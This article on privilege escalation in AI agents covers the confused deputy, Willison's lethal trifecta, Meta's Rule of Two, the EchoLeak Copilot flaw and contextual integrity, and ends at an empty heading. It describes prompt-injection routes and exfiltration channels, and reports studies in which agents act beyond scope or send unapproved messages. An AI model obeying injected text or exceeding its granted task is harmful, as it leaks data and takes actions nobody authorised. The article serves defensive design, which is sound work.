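# Privilege escalation in AI agents: merged contexts, tool permissions and access control

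## Agents, permissions and the boundaries they can cross

An AI agent is a language model that works towards a goal by calling tools and reading their results. A tool is a function that reads or changes something outside the model, such as a mailbox, a customer database or a payment service, and it runs with somebody's permissions. Privilege escalation means gaining access, or taking actions, beyond what someone has granted. Engineers have dealt with it for decades, first in operating systems and later in phone apps. The problem recurs with agents because one program reads text from many people and acts with permissions that belong to only some of them. An agent preparing a summary for an employee may open a file that the employee has no right to see, or send a message that nobody wanted sent. This can happen with or without an attacker planting text for the agent to read.

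### The loop and the context window

*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes agents as models that work for people by "calling tools in a loop". On each turn, the model receives text and produces either a message to the user or a tool call, which consists of the tool's name and the values to pass to it (its arguments). The model cannot run the call itself, so ordinary software around it runs the call and adds the result to the text the model receives on the next turn. The loop stops when the model produces an answer without a tool call.

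Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, write the choice of an action at step t like this:

aₜ ~ f( · | p, Trₜ₋₁, Mₜ )

Here f is the model and p is the user's prompt. Tr is the trajectory, a record of every earlier action and its result. M is the memory, which holds the developer's standing instructions and anything kept from earlier sessions. The tilde means that the model samples its action, so the same inputs can lead to a different action on another run. The paper's example is a cooking assistant whose user wants a healthy dinner recipe and the ingredients for it. The assistant searches for recipes, asks the user to pick one, fetches the ingredient list, checks the pantry and places an order. By the last step, its context window (all the text available to the model) contains text from the user, a recipe website, a stock list and notes from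 last month.

All of this reaches the model as one stretch of text. Conventional computers can keep instructions and data apart, and many processors won't execute anything in memory marked as data. Developers can train a model to treat certain passages only as data, but Christodorescu and colleagues point out that the separation then holds only with some probability, which depends on the input.

This allows prompt injection, in which text the agent reads leads it to act against its user's wishes. Prompt injection is hard to prevent because an agent has to follow some of the instructions it comes across, such as the oven temperature in a recipe or the directions for calling a tool in its documentation. Christodorescu and colleagues compare this to dynamic code loading, in which a running program fetches and runs new code, a practice security engineers still find hard to make safe.

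Siu and colleagues therefore define indirect prompt injection, which arrives through outside material, by two conditions: the instruction came from a source the system has not authenticated, and the resulting action does not serve the user's task. The oven temperature meets only the first. An email that causes an agent to forward customer records, when the user wanted a summary of the inbox, meets both. In one of their examples, a recipe page names which of the user's stored payment methods to charge. Buying the ingredients serves the task, so this is not an injection by their definition, but they still count it as a security violation because only the user should choose the payment method. Their formula for a secure action nonetheless permits the purchase, because it allows instructions from an unauthenticated source whenever the action serves the task. An outsider may therefore be able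 to do harm just by setting the details of a legitimate action.

### Principals, lists and tickets

The vocabulary of access control is much older than AI agents. In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* defined a principal as "the entity in a computer system to which authorizations are granted", and therefore as the unit of accountability. A principal may be a person, an organisation or a program. A resource is something a principal may try to access, such as a file or a mailbox.

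A system can record permissions in two ways. An access control list is attached to a resource and names the principals who may use it. When a request arrives, the system identifies the requester and checks the list for that name. A capability is held by the requester. Saltzer and Schroeder call it an unforgeable ticket, and presenting it is enough to prove that the holder may use the object it names. Most office software uses access control lists or something close to them, so a program requests a resource by name and the system decides based on the program's identity.

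Two design principles from the same paper recur in work on agents. The first is least privilege, which means that every program and every user "should operate using the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job", as quoted in Shostack + Friends Blog's *Star Wars and the Principle of Least Privilege* (2005). Saltzer and Schroeder's main reason was to limit the damage from an accident or an error, so the principle applies even when there is no attacker. The second is complete mediation, which requires a check on every access to every resource. Christodorescu and colleagues add that the system must not rely on a remembered approval, because users and circumstances may have changed since. The component that does the checking must sit where the program it controls cannot alter it.

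Privilege escalation can be vertical or horizontal, a distinction that *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu et al., 2026) takes from multi-user systems. Vertical escalation gives an ordinary user an administrator's powers, while horizontal escalation gives that user access to another ordinary user's files. An employee who reads a colleague's mail through a shared assistant has escalated horizontally. The paper also describes a pattern from Android phones in which two apps combine their permissions. One app can read email credentials and the other can reach the internet, so together they can send the credentials out, which neither could do alone. A single agent with a mailbox tool and a web tool already has both kinds of access.

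### Hardy's compiler

Norm Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy* is the best-known account of how a well-behaved program can break an access rule. Hardy tells a "nearly true story" from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare kept a compiler in a directory named SYSX. Staff wanted statistics on which language features customers used, so they had the compiler write these to a file called STAT in the same directory. To allow this, they gave the compiler a "home files license", which let it write to any file in SYSX. The directory also contained the billing records, in a file called BILL. When customers ran the compiler, they could name a file for it to write debugging output to.

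One user had come across the name BILL and supplied it as the destination for the debugging output. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which allowed the request because the compiler had a licence to write in SYSX. The debugging output overwrote the company's billing information.

The user didn't need permission to write to BILL, because the compiler had it. Hardy writes that the compiler "serves two masters". It had authority from Tymshare to write the statistics and authority from the user to write the debugging output, but it had no way to indicate to the operating system which one it was using for a given write. A program in this position is called a confused deputy. The licence is an example of ambient authority, meaning permissions that apply to everything a program does, whoever prompted the action. Hardy does not use that phrase, but later commentary does, including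 *The Confused Deputy*, Agent Communications Vault's notes on the paper.

Much of the paper describes fixes that failed. The compiler could not refuse every file outside the user's own directory, because people had good reasons to send output elsewhere. Checking for the name BILL was not enough, because there were other sensitive files and more would follow. As exceptions accumulated, the rule for opening a file grew to fourteen logical operators. Tymshare then added a system call that let a program "switch hats" to state whose authority it was using. This solved the compiler's problem, but some other applications needed more than two hats.

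Hardy preferred capabilities, each of which both identifies a file and proves the right to use it. The user gives the compiler a capability for the output file instead of a name. A user with no right to BILL has no capability for it, and so cannot direct the compiler to write there. The compiler keeps a separate capability for STAT.

An office assistant can be misused in the same way as the compiler. Suppose a manager connects it to a mailbox with an access token, a digital credential that lets its holder use a service within stated limits. This token allows reading and sending. The manager asks for a summary of the morning's mail, and one message, from outside the company, contains text asking for a copy of a contract. If the model acts on that text, it calls the sending tool, and the mail server accepts the valid token and sends the contract, even though the message's sender has no access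 to the mailbox. The token corresponds to the compiler's home files licence, and the message text to the file name. *LLM agents security duality* (2026), a survey, likewise describes the agent as a deputy that uses privileges on the user's behalf. Nik Kale, an engineer writing in SC Media's *After the identity fix*, observes that valid credentials establish who is making a request but not whether anyone asked for it.

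The comparison is imperfect. Tymshare's engineers could in principle have listed every situation in which the compiler wrote a file, while an agent composes its calls from whatever it has read. The wrongdoer in Hardy's case was also the compiler's own user, whereas the manager using the agent is the victim.

Writers on agents use "confused deputy" for two problems that need different fixes. Siu and colleagues use the term in its older sense. In their example, an employee without access to the personnel database asks an agent for everyone's salary, and the agent answers because its own account has access. Checking the request against the employee's permissions would stop it. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026), a study of multi-agent systems, applies the term to an agent with legitimate authority that injected content turns to an attacker's purpose: "The agent is authorized; the use is not intended."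 Checking the user's permissions would not stop this if the user is entitled to take the action, as when a manager's agent is tricked into sending a contract that the manager is allowed to send.

Some of the software that developers use to build agents reproduces Tymshare's conditions by default. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) reports an audit of the public code of LangChain and its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which handles payments. All of them let a developer decide which tools an agent has. ("Capability" in the paper's title means this menu of tools, and has little to do with Hardy's tickets.) None of them checks the values in each call against a policy before the call runs, unless the developer adds that check. In a test with a simulated merchant, a fixed model output proposed changing the account that receives the merchant's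 payouts. LangChain required only that the tool be on the menu and the account number have the right format, so it carried out the change.

This matters more because models do not reliably decline to propose such calls. Mellafe Zuvic also reports a test of 27 models in which planted text presented a forbidden action as a necessary part of the user's task. The 12 cheaper models attempted the action 60% of the time on average, and the 15 flagship models 19%. These were attempts in a sealed test environment, not actual breaches, and rates varied widely between models, with one flagship at zero. Even so, the results give little reason to leave the decision to the model.

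### Escalation as anything beyond the task

Ji and colleagues define privilege escalation by what the task requires, whereas the classic definition uses the permissions granted. For a user's query q, T_q is the minimal set of actions required to fulfil it, where an action is a tool call, including its arguments, or a message from one agent to another. An agent escalates its privileges if it produces any action τ ∉ T_q during the run. This definition applies least privilege to a single request, and it covers prompt injection, poisoned databases and misbehaving partner agents.

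Suppose an employee tells an assistant to answer Priya's latest email with the time of Thursday's budget meeting. The assistant runs under a company account that can open every calendar in the firm. T_q contains three actions, and the last three rows of the table show what else the assistant might do.

| Action | In T_q? | Within the employee's permissions? | Within the agent's permissions? |
|---|---|---|---|
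| Read Priya's latest email | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Read the employee's calendar for Thursday | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Send Priya the time | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Search the whole mailbox for "budget" | No | Yes | Yes |
| Send Priya the time, with all staff in copy | No | Yes | Yes |
| Open the finance director's calendar | No | No | Yes |

The last three actions are all escalations under Ji and colleagues' definition, but none of them exceeds the agent's own permissions. Only the one involving the director's calendar breaches a limit on the employee, and a system that checks only the agent's account will not detect that breach. An agent can thus go well beyond its task without failing a permission check or leaving a refusal in the logs. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) makes the related point that a sequence of authorised actions can cause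 harm in combination even when no single one of them would.

The weak part of the definition is T_q, which Ji and colleagues acknowledge is "often not known in advance." They assign it to an oracle, an ideal observer who knows what each request requires. This is less of a problem for a phone app, because the app has a fixed purpose and its developer can declare the permissions at installation. Christodorescu and colleagues show how an agent differs with the example of a user who asks a browser agent to comment on one numbered issue in GitLab, a service where programmers track their work. Least privilege means access only to that issue's page and comment box, and nobody could have written that policy before hearing the request. The user then asks for a summary of the issue, and the policy has to change while text from strangers is already in the context window.

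Even an oracle might not be able to identify a single minimal set. The time of the budget meeting probably appears in both the calendar and the emailed invitation. Either source is enough, so there are two minimal sets, and the definition gives no reason to prefer one. "Minimal" is also ambiguous, because it could mean the fewest actions or the least data exposed. Exporting the entire mailbox once takes fewer actions than three narrow lookups but exposes far more data.

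The definition also treats minor and serious unnecessary steps alike. An assistant that opens the room-booking page to make sure the meeting has not moved, when it didn't need to, has escalated in the same sense as one that writes to the whole staff. Enforcing the definition literally would stop agents from looking around, and people often use agents because they cannot list the steps themselves. Ji and colleagues do not enforce it this way; SEAgent, the defence in the same paper, uses labels and rules instead.

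Their study is also narrower than the formula because they assume that agents escalate only when hostile input prompts them to. Siu and colleagues describe a case without hostile input, in which the cooking assistant reads that a recipe recommends a particular brand of pan and adds a new skillet to the shopping cart without being told to. This counts as escalation under the formula, but the study's assumption excludes it.

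Siu and colleagues propose a looser test, which an action passes if it serves the task, even if the task does not require it. Checking the room booking then passes, as it should. But "serves" is a broad term. In another of their examples, the cooking assistant turns on a microphone to record the household's conversation, which might well mention useful ingredients. They rule this out because a request for recipes does not authorise recording. Few people would disagree, but this reasoning assumes we already know what the user has permitted, which the test was meant to determine.

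The task-based definition also misses some cases. When the employee asks for everyone's salary, the agent must query the personnel database to fulfill the request, so the query belongs to T_q and does not count as escalation, even though it is a textbook confused deputy. The oracle could exclude the query only if it also had information about what the employee is entitled to ask for, which brings back the older notion of a grant. Each definition covers cases that the other misses. The older one has the practical advantage that software can test it when the call is made, provided someone has written down both the user's and the agent's permissions.

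### Context collapse

Permissions specify who may open a file, but little about what should happen to its contents once they are in a context window with material from other sources. The usual name for this mixing is context collapse, a term from research on social media.

In an account reproduced on downes.ca, the researcher danah boyd traces the idea of context collapse to a 2002 MIT Media Lab thesis, which used the term "collapsed contexts" and drew on the sociologist Erving Goffman and on Joshua Meyrowitz's book *No Sense of Place*. boyd then applied the idea to Friendster, an early social network where separate groups of members discovered they were all using the same site. Michael Wesch put "context collapse" in the title of a 2009 article about YouTube, and boyd thinks they were both drawing on common sources. Marwick and boyd wrote in *I Tweet Honestly, I Tweet Passionately* (2011)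 that social media "collapse multiple audiences into single contexts". For example, people talk differently to an employer than to old friends, but a public post reaches both.

Moss, Watkins and colleagues (2026), in *Context Collapse*, carried the term over to generative AI at work, after interviews with 15 professionals. They give the case of a lawyer with two clients, who must keep the clients' affairs apart even when the documents look much alike. Systems that store a user's files and past conversations have few ways to mark where one client ends and the other begins. A radiologist told them of asking about a middle-aged man and getting answers about children's diseases. Their concern is mostly with usefulness, and the cost they describe is largely extra work for the user. (Agent engineers also use the phrase for a loss of detail: in Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Context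 Engineering*, a model rewriting its accumulated notes cut them from 18,282 tokens, or word fragments, to 122 in one step, and accuracy fell from 66.7% to 57.1%.)

According to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), developers train most language models to deal with one user at a time and do not train them to keep track of who may see what. An agent that handles requests from several principals in one context window therefore "has no reliable internal model of which information belongs to whom". On Twitter, the audiences were merged but the speaker still knew which remark was meant for whom, whereas an agent's own reading material is merged. The agent can lose track of the rule that one client must not see another's file, or that a stranger's email should be treated as information and not as instructions. In this respect, leaks between users and prompt injection are the same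 failure.

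## Mapping what an agent reads and what it can reach

Whoever grants an agent access therefore needs to know beforehand what text it will receive and what it could do in response. A practical way to find out is to list the sources the agent reads, the outlets through which data can leave, and the systems it can change.

An organisation has to know which agents it has before it can map any of them. Many organisations don't know this, according to *82% of Enterprises Have Unknown AI Agents in Their Environments* (2026), a survey of enterprises by the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit that publishes security guidance.

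### Sources, outlets and changes

The lists should start from the agent's accounts and access tokens, because a token can allow more than the tool's name suggests. A tool named "read latest message" may use a token that gives access to the whole mailbox.

The map should record who is entitled to read each source and who can write to it. Write access is easy to forget. For example, if customers type their own delivery notes, a customer database that looks internal can contain text from strangers that the agent may read.

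Ji and colleagues went through every kind of event in their formal model of an agent system and derived five routes by which an attacker could cause an escalation. These routes serve as a checklist for this part of the map, and the table lists what to record for each one.

| Route | What to write down | Examples in an office |
|---|---|---|
| User queries | Everyone who can type a request to the agent | Staff, and customers if the agent also runs a public chat |
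| Tool results | Every tool that returns text an outsider may have written | Incoming mail, web pages, calendar invitations |
| Retrieved documents | Everyone who can add to the collections the agent searches | A shared drive, a wiki, notes from earlier sessions |
| Messages from other agents | Which agents can send it requests, and who instructs them | A supplier's scheduling agent |
| Third-party agents | Which agents built elsewhere take part, and what tools they hold | A bought-in travel agent |

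"Retrieved documents" refers to retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a prepared collection for passages similar to the request and adds them to the context window. Ji and colleagues treat an agent's memory as a collection of this kind, so saved notes belong under "retrieved documents" too. Unlike the other routes, the last one concerns what an outside agent does with its own tools, under instructions its maker wrote, so the map has to include that agent's tools as well.

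The checklist has a gap because Ji and colleagues assume that the tools come from a trusted supplier. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, lists compromised tools among the main threats in its *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, since whatever a tool returns goes straight into the model's context. A sixth line recording who maintains each tool would close the gap.

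Outlets are harder to list than sources because many of them don't look like ways of sending anything. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) explains in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that any tool that can make a web request can carry data out, and so can an image that loads from an outside server or a link that the user clicks. Comments on a document shared with another company are also outlets. The map should record who could receive data through each outlet.

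The third list covers everything the agent can change, such as records, files, settings, payments and its own memory. The list is more useful if it also shows which changes someone could undo and how soon anyone would notice them.

### Why tools have to be judged together

Organisations often approve tools one at a time. Suppose one reviewer approves a tool that reads contracts, because the agent works for an employee who is allowed to read them and the tool cannot send anything. Another approves a tool that opens web pages, because it holds no company data. Each decision is reasonable on its own, but an agent with both tools can read a contract and include part of it in a web request, much as the two phone apps described earlier could combine their permissions.

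More formally, if π(t) is the set of risky properties that tool t has, then an agent with tools t₁ to tₙ has the properties

π(t₁) ∪ π(t₂) ∪ … ∪ π(tₙ)

The reviewer has to judge this union because adding a tool that looks harmless can complete a dangerous combination, and removing an alarming one may change nothing if another tool has the same property.

The best-known dangerous combination of capabilities is Willison's "lethal trifecta" of June 2025: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally in a way that could send that data out. If an agent has all three, an outsider who gets text in front of it can have it fetch the private data and transmit it.

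A single tool connection can supply all three. Willison's example is the official server that connects agents to GitHub, a site where programmers store and discuss code. The server uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools and data. An agent using this server could read both private code repositories and public issues, which anyone can file. It could also create pull requests (proposed code changes), which could expose the private material.

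Vendors have promptly fixed most of the published cases, usually by closing the channel through which data could leave. That works when one company controls the whole product. But when a user connects a mail tool from one supplier to a web tool from another, neither supplier can fix the combination. Simon Willison advises such users to avoid combining access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. He distrusts filters that claim to catch 95% of attacks, because an attacker can keep trying until one gets through.

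### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), published on 31 October, extends this reasoning to harms other than theft. Its form comes partly from a rule for browser programmers. In Chromium's *The Rule Of 2*, the project behind Google's Chrome tells them to combine no more than two of untrustworthy inputs, an unsafe programming language and high privilege. Meta's rule is that, until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of these properties in any session:

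- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it can reach sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

"Changing state" means altering anything outside the model, such as a record or a setting. A new session starts with an empty context window. If a task needs all three properties in one session, Meta says the agent should not run autonomously and its actions need human approval or another reliable check.

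The first property is the same in both schemes. Meta's second property is broader than Willison's because it includes systems that hold nothing secret but would be dangerous if misused. Its third is broader because it covers making changes as well as sending messages. An agent that reads strangers' mail and can delete company files, but cannot send anything, violates the Rule of Two even though it does not have the full trifecta.

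Meta's main example is an email assistant, which a developer can bring within the rule in three ways. Letting it read only mail from trusted senders removes A. Running it in a test environment with no real data removes B. Letting it send only to trusted recipients, or having a person check each draft, removes C. An agent may also change configuration during a session. For instance, it could browse the web first and gain access to internal systems only after its ability to communicate has been permanently switched off.

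In *New prompt injection papers*, Willison (2025) welcomed the rule because the trifecta covers only data theft. He objected, however, that Meta's diagram labelled the overlap between any two properties "safe", since an agent that reads strangers' text and can change things may do harm without any private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that property B covers every sensitive system, so an agent without it may write and communicate freely only where nothing important to the user's security is at stake, as in a sealed test environment. Meta then changed the label to "lower risk".

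The reply answers the objection, but it makes the rule depend heavily on what the reviewer counts as sensitive. Ji and colleagues tested a smart-home agent that takes messages from guests and can open the front door. A guest's message could get the door opened, even though the model had been specially trained to resist injection. No private data had to leave the house, so the trifecta does not cover this case. The Rule of Two covers it if the reviewer has marked the lock as a sensitive system, which most people would. The right marking is less obvious for an agent that reads public comments and posts replies from a company's social media account. A workable test for B is whether the organisation would mind a stranger controlling the system.

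Other pairs can do harm too. An agent that has private data and a way to send it out can send a customer list to the wrong address by mistake, even if it has read no hostile text. Meta says the rule doesn't cover agent mistakes or excessive privileges, and presents it as a supplement to least privilege. An agent with only A and B can still mislead its user. It might read an email with false bank details for a supplier and repeat them in a summary. The employee might then pay the wrong account. Meta classes misinformation in a response as a lower-consequence outcome, which may be wrong for an accounts department.

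Looking at only one session can also miss untrusted text saved in an earlier one. Frontier Model Forum warns that text planted in an agent's memory can affect its decisions long after the source has gone. An agent might read web pages and save notes on Monday, then use those notes on Tuesday while it reads customer records and sends mail. Neither session appears to have all three properties, but Tuesday's does once the notes count as untrusted. The map should therefore treat anything the agent saved after reading outsiders' text as untrusted.

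Both schemes also reduce a matter of degree to yes or no. For example, a message from a "trusted sender" may contain untrusted text forwarded from a stranger. Even so, a crude count of properties has an advantage over a filter, because it doesn't depend on recognising an attack. Willison cites a study by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues that tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and related attacks. Attackers who could adapt their attempts got past most of them more than 90% of the time.

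### A worked example

Suppose a company wants an assistant for its sales staff. The assistant will read each employee's inbox, search the web and open the pages it finds, look up records in a customer database, and send mail. For now, assume that the assistant can only read the database and that only staff can write to it. The table shows which of Willison's three properties each tool has, and the last column lists the changes that also count under the Rule of Two.

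| Tool | Text from outsiders | Private data | Way to send data out | Changes something |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inbox (reading) | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Web search and page opening | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Customer database (reading) | No | Yes | No | No |
| Outgoing mail | No | No | Yes | Yes |

The assistant has all three properties, although no single tool does. Removing web search would leave all three in place, even though the open web is where people expect hostile text. The inbox supplies two of them, because it is private and anyone who knows the employee's address can write to it, and outgoing mail supplies the third.

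Removing any other single tool fails as well. Without the database, the inbox still contains private data. Without the inbox, the web supplies outsiders' text and the database supplies the private data. Without outgoing mail, the assistant can still send data out in the address of a page it opens. The smallest removal that works is therefore two tools, and it has to be the right two. Of the six possible pairs, three break the combination:

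- Removing web search and outgoing mail leaves no outlet.
- Removing the inbox and the database leaves no private data.
- Removing the inbox and web search leaves no text from outsiders.

Whether an attacker can easily receive data through a search tool depends on how the tool works. Some search tools return short extracts from the provider's index and cannot open pages. The provider still sees each query, but a stranger who planted text in an email has no easy way to receive anything through these tools. If the company using the agent accepts that disclosure to the provider, it only needs to remove the agent's ability to send mail.

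Sales staff would probably object to losing any of these tools, and the company can often restrict a tool instead of removing it. Here, two limits could close both outlets and keep the tools mostly useful. The assistant could write drafts for the employee to send, and it could open only web addresses that the search service returned, not ones it composed itself. Meta suggests the second limit for a travel assistant, and network controls can enforce it from outside the agent. The first limit depends on employees reading the drafts, and Meta lists users approving actions without checking them as one way its rule can fail.

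Now suppose the staff want the assistant to correct customers' details in the database. The trifecta is still incomplete, because this change gives data no new way out. But the assistant now violates the Rule of Two, because it reads strangers' mail, has access to customer records and can alter them. A planted email could cause it to change a customer's delivery address. The company could hold such changes until an employee approves them, or let the assistant make them only in sessions that have not read any outside text.

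The assumption about who writes to the database also needs checking. If customers can fill in a notes field, the database contains both private data and outsiders' text, just like the inbox. Removing the inbox and web search would then not be enough, although removing both outlets still would.

### EchoLeak

EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, shows that data can leave a product by a route that a list of its tools would miss. Copilot is the assistant built into Word, Outlook, Teams and other Microsoft office programs, and it can draw on a user's mail and files to answer questions. Researchers at Aim Security, a startup, found that an outsider could extract this material by emailing the user. According to Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, the user did not have to click on anything, and Aim called it the first known "zero-click"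 attack on an AI agent.

The email came from an outsider who was not allowed to read the user's files, but Copilot was, and it processed the email together with private material. Adir Gruss, Aim's co-founder, told Goldman that the basic design flaw was using trusted and untrusted data in the same "thought process".

Data could leave through the display of the answer. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reports that the exploit relied on images that the software fetched automatically. Fetching an image sends a request to a server, and that request can carry data. A reviewer who had listed only the tools for sending messages would have missed this outlet. The paper's proposed fixes include stricter limits on what a displayed answer may load and access rules based on where each piece of text came from.

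The public record of the flaw, GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), gives two severity scores out of 10. Microsoft assigned 9.3 (critical), and the US National Vulnerability Database assigned 7.5 (high). In both assessments, an attacker needed no account and no action by the user. The scores differ partly because Microsoft assumed that the flaw let an attacker affect resources beyond the vulnerable component's authority. Microsoft also recorded a small risk that the attacker could alter data, while the database recorded none.

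Aim reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft tried a first fix in April and found further problems in May. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* dates the final patch to May. Aim published its findings on 11 June. Gruss told Goldman that the repair had taken five months, partly because Microsoft needed time to involve the right teams in a new kind of problem. He considered this very slow. Microsoft made the repair on its own systems, so customers had nothing to install.

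There is no known case of anyone using EchoLeak against a customer. Microsoft said no customers were affected, and the US cybersecurity agency CISA listed exploitation as "none" three days after publication. Data could still leak from Copilot after this outlet was closed. In June 2026, The Next Web reported SearchLeak, a separate flaw in Copilot's enterprise search that could expose mail, calendar entries and files after one click.

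### How many agents hold broad permissions

Surveys from 2026 suggest that broad access is common, though companies that sell access controls for agents sponsored several of them. Cequence Security, one such company, and the research firm Enterprise Management Associates surveyed 202 IT and security leaders at organisations that had at least 1,000 employees and were deploying or evaluating agents. *Survey finds AI access controls lag behind confidence* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that 94% were confident their agents had no more access than they needed, but only 33% said they gave agents least-privilege access. The rest relied on broad standing permissions, which some reviewed periodically and others rarely or never.

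The Cloud Security Alliance got a very different answer about excess access in a survey sponsored by Aembit, which sells identity and access management for agents. In *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (Baron, 2026), 74% of respondents agreed that agents often receive more access than their tasks require, although 53% agreed only "somewhat". The two results probably don't measure the same thing, since one question was about confidence in an organisation's own controls and the other was whether respondents agreed with a criticism of agents in general. The 33% figure is probably more informative than either because it describes a practice.

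Baron also gives a likely reason for the excess. At 43% of organisations, agents use shared or generic service accounts, and at 31% they operate under a human user's identity (respondents could choose more than one answer). An agent using one of these accounts gets all of the account's access, including any granted years ago for another purpose.

In the Cequence survey, 65% of respondents had seen an agent act outside its intended scope, and 29% said the incident had a measurable effect on the business. In another Cloud Security Alliance survey, *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026), which the agent-security vendor Zenity commissioned, 53% reported scope violations. Respondents judged the intended scope for themselves, so an unnecessary file search and a serious leak may count equally.

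*AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) reports on a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers. Of these, 70% now let AI take actions that would have required a person's approval a year earlier, and 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent takes. Only a quarter chose explicitly defining what an agent may do as one of their two main controls. Raghu Nandakumara of the security company Illumio told Zorz that organisations delay setting limits because it is hard to say what a new agent should be allowed to do, and nobody wants to disrupt a useful workflow. They plan to restrict the agent once they understand it better, but in his experience they rarely do.

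Agents can keep their access after people stop using them. Lagonsin reports that organisations in the Cequence survey had abandoned, discontinued or indefinitely paused 31% of their agent pilots, and warns that the credentials issued for testing may still work. A map of what agents can reach should include those pilots until someone has confirmed that their credentials no longer work.

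## How contexts merge and how to keep them apart

A map of an agent's reach shows where information could go. To judge whether it should go there, a reviewer also needs to know the terms on which people shared it. The context window rarely includes those terms, so the agent has to guess them.

### Contextual integrity

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum set out the theory of contextual integrity in a 2004 law review article. It holds that a flow of information is proper when it follows the norms of the setting the information came from. A doctor may pass a patient's test results to a specialist, but not to the patient's employer. The results are equally sensitive in both cases, so marking them "confidential" doesn't specify who may receive them.

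*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) lists five parameters for each norm: sender, receiver, subject, information type and transmission principle. The transmission principle is the condition under which the information may move, such as consent or professional confidence. For example, an employee may properly tell the personnel department about a weekly hospital appointment to arrange time off, but changing any one parameter can make the flow improper.

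| Parameter | In the example | A change that would probably break the norm |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | The employee | A colleague who overheard |
| Receiver | The personnel department | The whole team |
| Subject | The employee | The employee's sister |
| Information type | Appointment times | The diagnosis |
| Transmission principle | In confidence, to arrange time off | To help decide on a promotion |

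An assistant with access to the calendar can easily break this norm. If a colleague asks when the employee is free on Tuesday, the assistant can properly answer "not between ten and eleven", but answering "at the hospital until eleven" would share details of the appointment with a new receiver and for a new purpose.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian extend contextual integrity from disclosures to actions. They treat a request in an email as a flow from its author, through the agent, to whatever the agent changes. The transmission principle becomes the authority that the user gave the agent. On this view, prompt injection also breaches contextual integrity, because it supplies a false value for one of the flow's parameters, such as a forged approval.

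The theory doesn't supply the norms, and people disagree about them. In *PiSAs*, Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues (2026) wrote office scenarios and labelled each fact for whether it suited the task and who could properly see it. Human reviewers agreed with 86.5% of the labels on whether a fact suited the task and 80.6% of the labels on who could see it. If people dispute about one in five judgements of who may see a fact, even in invented cases, an organisation can't expect an agent to infer its rules reliably and has to write down the ones that matter.

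### A definition of leakage

Siu and colleagues give a definition of cross-context information leakage that software could in principle check. Suppose an action sends a piece of information x to a set of destinations D. Let L(x) be the set of sources that x came from, and let R be the permitted pairs of source and destination. The action leaks if

∃ s ∈ L(x), ∃ d ∈ D : (s, d) ∉ R

In words, at least one source of the information has no permission to send to at least one destination. In the paper's example, a customer service agent loads User A's account balance to answer A's question, then mentions the balance to User B. The source is A, the destination is B, and R does not contain that pair. The agent may still tell A the balance in A's own session.

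The definition is usefully strict, since an answer that combines ten sources and has five readers requires all fifty source-reader pairs to be permitted. But R records only who may send to whom, which leaves out most of the five parameters. For example, the personnel department may receive an employee's appointment times to arrange leave but may not use them to decide a promotion, even though the source and destination are the same in both cases. The paper also uses pairs in R to mean two different things, either that a user may read a calendar or that one party's data may go to another. An implementation of this check should keep these two kinds of permission in separate lists.

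Contexts merge in five main places. Each tends to lose a particular rule, and each has a separation that restores it.

| Where contexts merge | Rule that disappears | Separation that restores it |
|---|---|---|
| Several requests in one message | Which request the user approved | A separate permission, and if necessary a separate session, for each request |
| Retrieval from stores with different readers | Who may read each document | A permission check at retrieval |
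| Memory kept between sessions | Whose information it is and what it was for | Memory for each user and purpose, and deletion after the task |
| One agent serving several people | Who may hear each fact | A session for each audience, with retrieval limited to what that audience may read |
| One service serving several organisations | Which organisation the data belongs to | Separate stores, or a check of the organisation on every request |

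### Several requests in one message

A single email can contain one request that the user has authorised and another that the user has not. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested this with 100 scenarios from 50 professional fields. In each, the user had authorised the agent to take certain internal actions, such as creating a ticket or updating a tracker, when a named colleague asked. That colleague then forwarded an outsider's email and asked for both an authorised action and a message to the outsider that the user had not approved. The message might confirm a commitment to a vendor or tell a recruiter what someone earned. No contact was labelled as internal or external, so the agent had to work this out from their email addresses.

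Claude Sonnet 4.6 sent the unapproved message in only 6% of the scenarios, but GPT-5.4 did so in about a third (34%) and GPT-5.2 in nearly two thirds (65%). Nobody in these scenarios forged an approval or tried to persuade the agent. The agents seem to have treated permission for one item in the thread as permission for everything in it. (A Claude model also wrote the scenarios, so the ranking deserves some caution.)

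The researchers then added a sentence from the user saying that external communication needed sign-off. Violations fell to zero for GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and to 12% for GPT-5.2, while the agents still completed the authorised action at a high rate. An explicit boundary is therefore worth writing, and it takes only a sentence. But agents can still break an instruction, as GPT-5.2 sometimes did. A firmer separation is to run the internal request in a session that has no tool for sending mail outside the company, and leave the outgoing message for the user to start.

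### Retrieval from stores with different readers

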